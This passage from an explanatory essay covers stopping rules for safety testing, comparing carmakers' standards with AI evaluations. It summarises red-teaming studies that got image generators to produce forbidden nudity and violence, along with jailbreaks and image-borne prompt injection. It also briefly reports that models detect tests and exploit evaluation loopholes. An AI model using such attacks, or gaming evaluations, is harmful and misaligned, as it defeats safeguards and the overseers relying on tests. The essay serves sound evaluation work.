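The standard includes an example for automatic brakes, which compares unintended braking with rear-end collisions caused by human drivers. The manufacturer divides the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of these collisions. Suppose this gives one collision every 2 million kilometres, and the manufacturer doubles the distance as a safety margin. (These figures are invented.) It will then accept one unintended braking every 4 million kilometres. The example uses a Poisson model, which assumes that events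 are independent and occur at a constant rate. Under that model, the chance of seeing no event in d kilometres is

e^(−d/4,000,000)

This falls to 5 percent at about 12 million kilometres, so the manufacturer can stop if it drives that far without unintended braking. The calculation applies to one hazardous behaviour at a time, so the carmaker would need one target for its VLM stopping without reason and another for continuing towards a person.

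This is a real stopping rule, but the manufacturer has to supply the numbers. Betschinske and colleagues write that there is no broad agreement on how much testing is necessary. The same calculation gives impractically long test distances for more highly automated cars. A draft of a related specification, ISO/TS 5083, nevertheless suggests that cars at automation level 3 need about as much road testing as current level 2 systems. Betschinske and colleagues also reviewed proposals for reducing test driving, and found that all had substantial gaps and none could fully replace road tests.

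AI developers have published much vaguer rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do more in practice. But if a company hasn't said how much risk it accepts, outsiders can't tell whether its tests were sufficient.

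OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* contains test results but no stopping rule. OpenAI tested two new image models, Sunburst and Flare, with their usual safeguards on a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For sexual content, 0.52 percent of prompts to Sunburst and 1.04 percent of prompts to Flare produced a forbidden image that the safeguards didn't block, compared with 2.07 percent for the previous version. These percentages are consistent with one, two and four such images, respectively, from a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in this measure are statistically significant, and limits its findings to that set of prompts and the configurations it tested.

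For extremism, both new models had a failure rate of 0.00 percent. The figures for that category are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. Even if those prompts were a random sample, seeing no failures in 39 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7.4 percent.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This could affect any stopping rule, because even a long run of clean tests would be weak evidence about how such a model behaves in real use. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it doesn't prescribe a stopping rule.

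### RISE and newer image generators

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the search method. The team, from the AI security company White Circle, tested whether commercial image generators would produce forbidden nudity. Their program develops general strategies for writing prompts instead of rewriting prompts one at a time. It stopped after a fixed budget of 2,500 image requests for developing strategies and 1,500 for reusing the best five. Each prompt had three tries and counted as a success if at least one image broke the rule.

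| Image generator | Developing strategies, confirmed by people | Reusing the best five, confirmed by people | Reusing the best five, according to the automated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% | 24.4% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.7% | 9.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% |

The researchers also reproduced three earlier methods, which succeeded 92 to 100 percent of the time on older models with weaker protection but never on DALL·E 3. An evaluator who stopped after trying them on DALL·E 3 could have honestly reported that no attack worked. The same thing happened on a test system the researchers built. An attacker trained against a loose filter succeeded with 13 percent of images, but with none when the filter became stricter. RISE still succeeded with nearly 5 percent of prompts on the strict version, according to the automated judge.

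A poor judge can also lead an evaluator to stop searching too early. NudeNet, a detector used in earlier studies, recognised only 8 percent of the DALL·E 3 images that people had labelled as clear violations. If an evaluator ran 300 tests with a judge like that and made no discoveries, the bound on the discovery probability would be about 12.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

A result for one kind of harm doesn't carry over to another. GPT-Image-2 was the hardest of the three models to get nudity from, but attempts to get graphic violence from it succeeded an estimated 19 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for DALL·E 3. The estimates for violence are less certain than those for nudity, because people agreed less about what counted as graphic violence and the researchers used different programs to write the prompts.

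Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reported that White Circle tried newer models after the original tests and found them easier to attack. According to EURweb, the success rate was 20.7 percent for Nano Banana 2.1, compared with 9.5 percent for Nano Banana 2, and 7.8 percent for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, compared with 3.3 percent for GPT-Image-2.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain such large increases. When Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated their search on their own test system, the success rate ranged only from about 3.7 to 5.6 percent. But EURweb gives neither the number of prompts nor any repeated runs for the newer models, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The cause is also unknown. White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers prioritized capabilities over safeguards.

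In OpenAI's own tests, however, Flare produced forbidden sexual images at half the rate of the previous version. The two sets of tests don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while RISE looked for strategies that worked against each model and tried every prompt three times. The safeguards may also have differed.

In Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), Dmitrii Kharlapenko, who led the study, said that safety tests for image generators lack agreed minimum standards. White Circle also wants governments to require independent testing, which could bring business to companies like it. Its results still show why a claim about one version of a model shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.

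### When a claim lapses

A carmaker that updates its VLM can reuse some of its evidence from the old version. If the old version was right on a frame and the new one is wrong, the two must have given different answers. The new failure rate is therefore at most the old failure rate plus the share of frames on which the versions disagree.

Counting disagreements doesn't require a judge, so the carmaker can run both versions on 30,000 independent, unlabelled frames from its fleet. If the versions never disagree, the rule of three limits the disagreement rate to 0.01 percent. A bound of 0.20 percent on the old version's failure rate then becomes 0.21 percent for the new one. Confidence drops from 95 to 90 percent because either bound could be wrong. If the versions disagree on 300 frames, the carmaker can't keep its old bound, but it knows which frames to examine first. This method offers no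 protection against attackers, who can search for frames on which the versions differ.

A claim can also lapse when people start using the model differently. Many image generators now edit pictures that users upload, so an attacker can put instructions in the picture. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) reports success rates for such attacks of up to 80.9 percent on Nano Banana Pro and 70.1 percent on GPT-Image-1.5. A search that varied only text prompts would have missed them. Similarly, the carmaker would need new tests if it put its VLM in a delivery van with a higher camera.

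New attacks can undermine a claim even if the model and its use stay the same. Researchers at the security company Mindgard found that a slightly altered version of a popular prompt made ChatGPT produce violent and sexualised images. *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, says that OpenAI added safeguards but that further small changes to the prompt still worked. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, expected to find other kinds of forbidden image "if we spent more time doing so", which suggests that the researchers stopped before they ran out of failures to find.

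Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard later found the attack also worked on Grok, another company's model. Developers therefore need to follow attacks on their competitors' models and try those attacks on their own models.

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring a system after release, which can include checking whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. The carmaker should decide beforehand what result would reopen its search. If it claims a failure rate below 0.20 percent and audits 10,000 independent frames from the road, it should expect at most 20 failures. If the true rate were 0.20 percent, 30 or more failures would occur only about 2 percent of the time, so 30 failures is a reasonable trigger. A confirmed failure mode that isn't on the carmaker's list should also reopen the search, whatever the overall rate.

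### What the carmaker can claim

Suppose the carmaker ends its adaptive search when the score on random frames reaches 20. If the money had run out first, it would have had to report the search as unfinished. The carmaker then repairs the failure modes it has found and tests the repaired VLM on new frames. The table shows the results, which are invented, like the rest of the campaign.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support | What reopens the search |
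|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random frames for each of 360 listed combinations, no failures | No listed combination is a failure mode | No narrower failure mode exists within a combination | A new condition, such as deer |
| 3,000 random frames from 120 scenes, no failures | The failure rate on similar roads is below 0.20% | The VLM is as safe in snow | A new region, camera or model version |
| The search found 15 of 20 planted failures | It finds at least half of failures like these | It finds at least half of all natural failures | A new search method or judge |
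| Ten contractors attacked for a week each, without success | A similar contractor has at most a 26% chance of success | Someone with a copy of the VLM would fail | A leaked copy or a new attack |
| A proof of the radar override program | The program changes "continue" to "stop" whenever the radar reports an object within ten metres | The car stops for objects the radar misses | A change to the program or radar |

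The tests of listed combinations come closest to showing that the carmaker has found every failure mode. If the VLM failed on 36 percent of frames in one combination, the chance of it answering all 20 correctly would be 0.64²⁰, or about 0.013 percent. Even after allowing for the chance of error in each of the 360 combinations, the carmaker can say with 95 percent confidence that no combination has a failure rate above 36 percent, well below the 60 percent that defines a failure mode. If the judge catches only 80 percent of failures, the limit rises to 45 percent, which is still below 60 percent.

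Each statistical claim in the table has its own 95 percent confidence level. If the carmaker publishes the claims about listed combinations and the overall failure rate together, it can be only 90 percent confident that both are true. It could word its statement like this:

> We tested version 7 of the model on 360 listed combinations of weather, light, hazard and distance. None is a failure mode, which we define as a set of conditions in which the model fails at least 60 percent of the time. On roads like those in our recordings, which contain no snow, the model gives a wrong answer on fewer than 1 frame in 500. We are 90 percent confident that both statements are true. Ten contractors, who could send images and read the answers, each spent a week trying to make the model answer "continue" with a person in the lane, and none succeeded. We have not tested attackers who have a copy of the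 model. We will withdraw this statement and resume testing if we change the model, the camera or the region of use, if our cars encounter a failure mode that is not on our list, or if we learn of a relevant attack that we have not tried.
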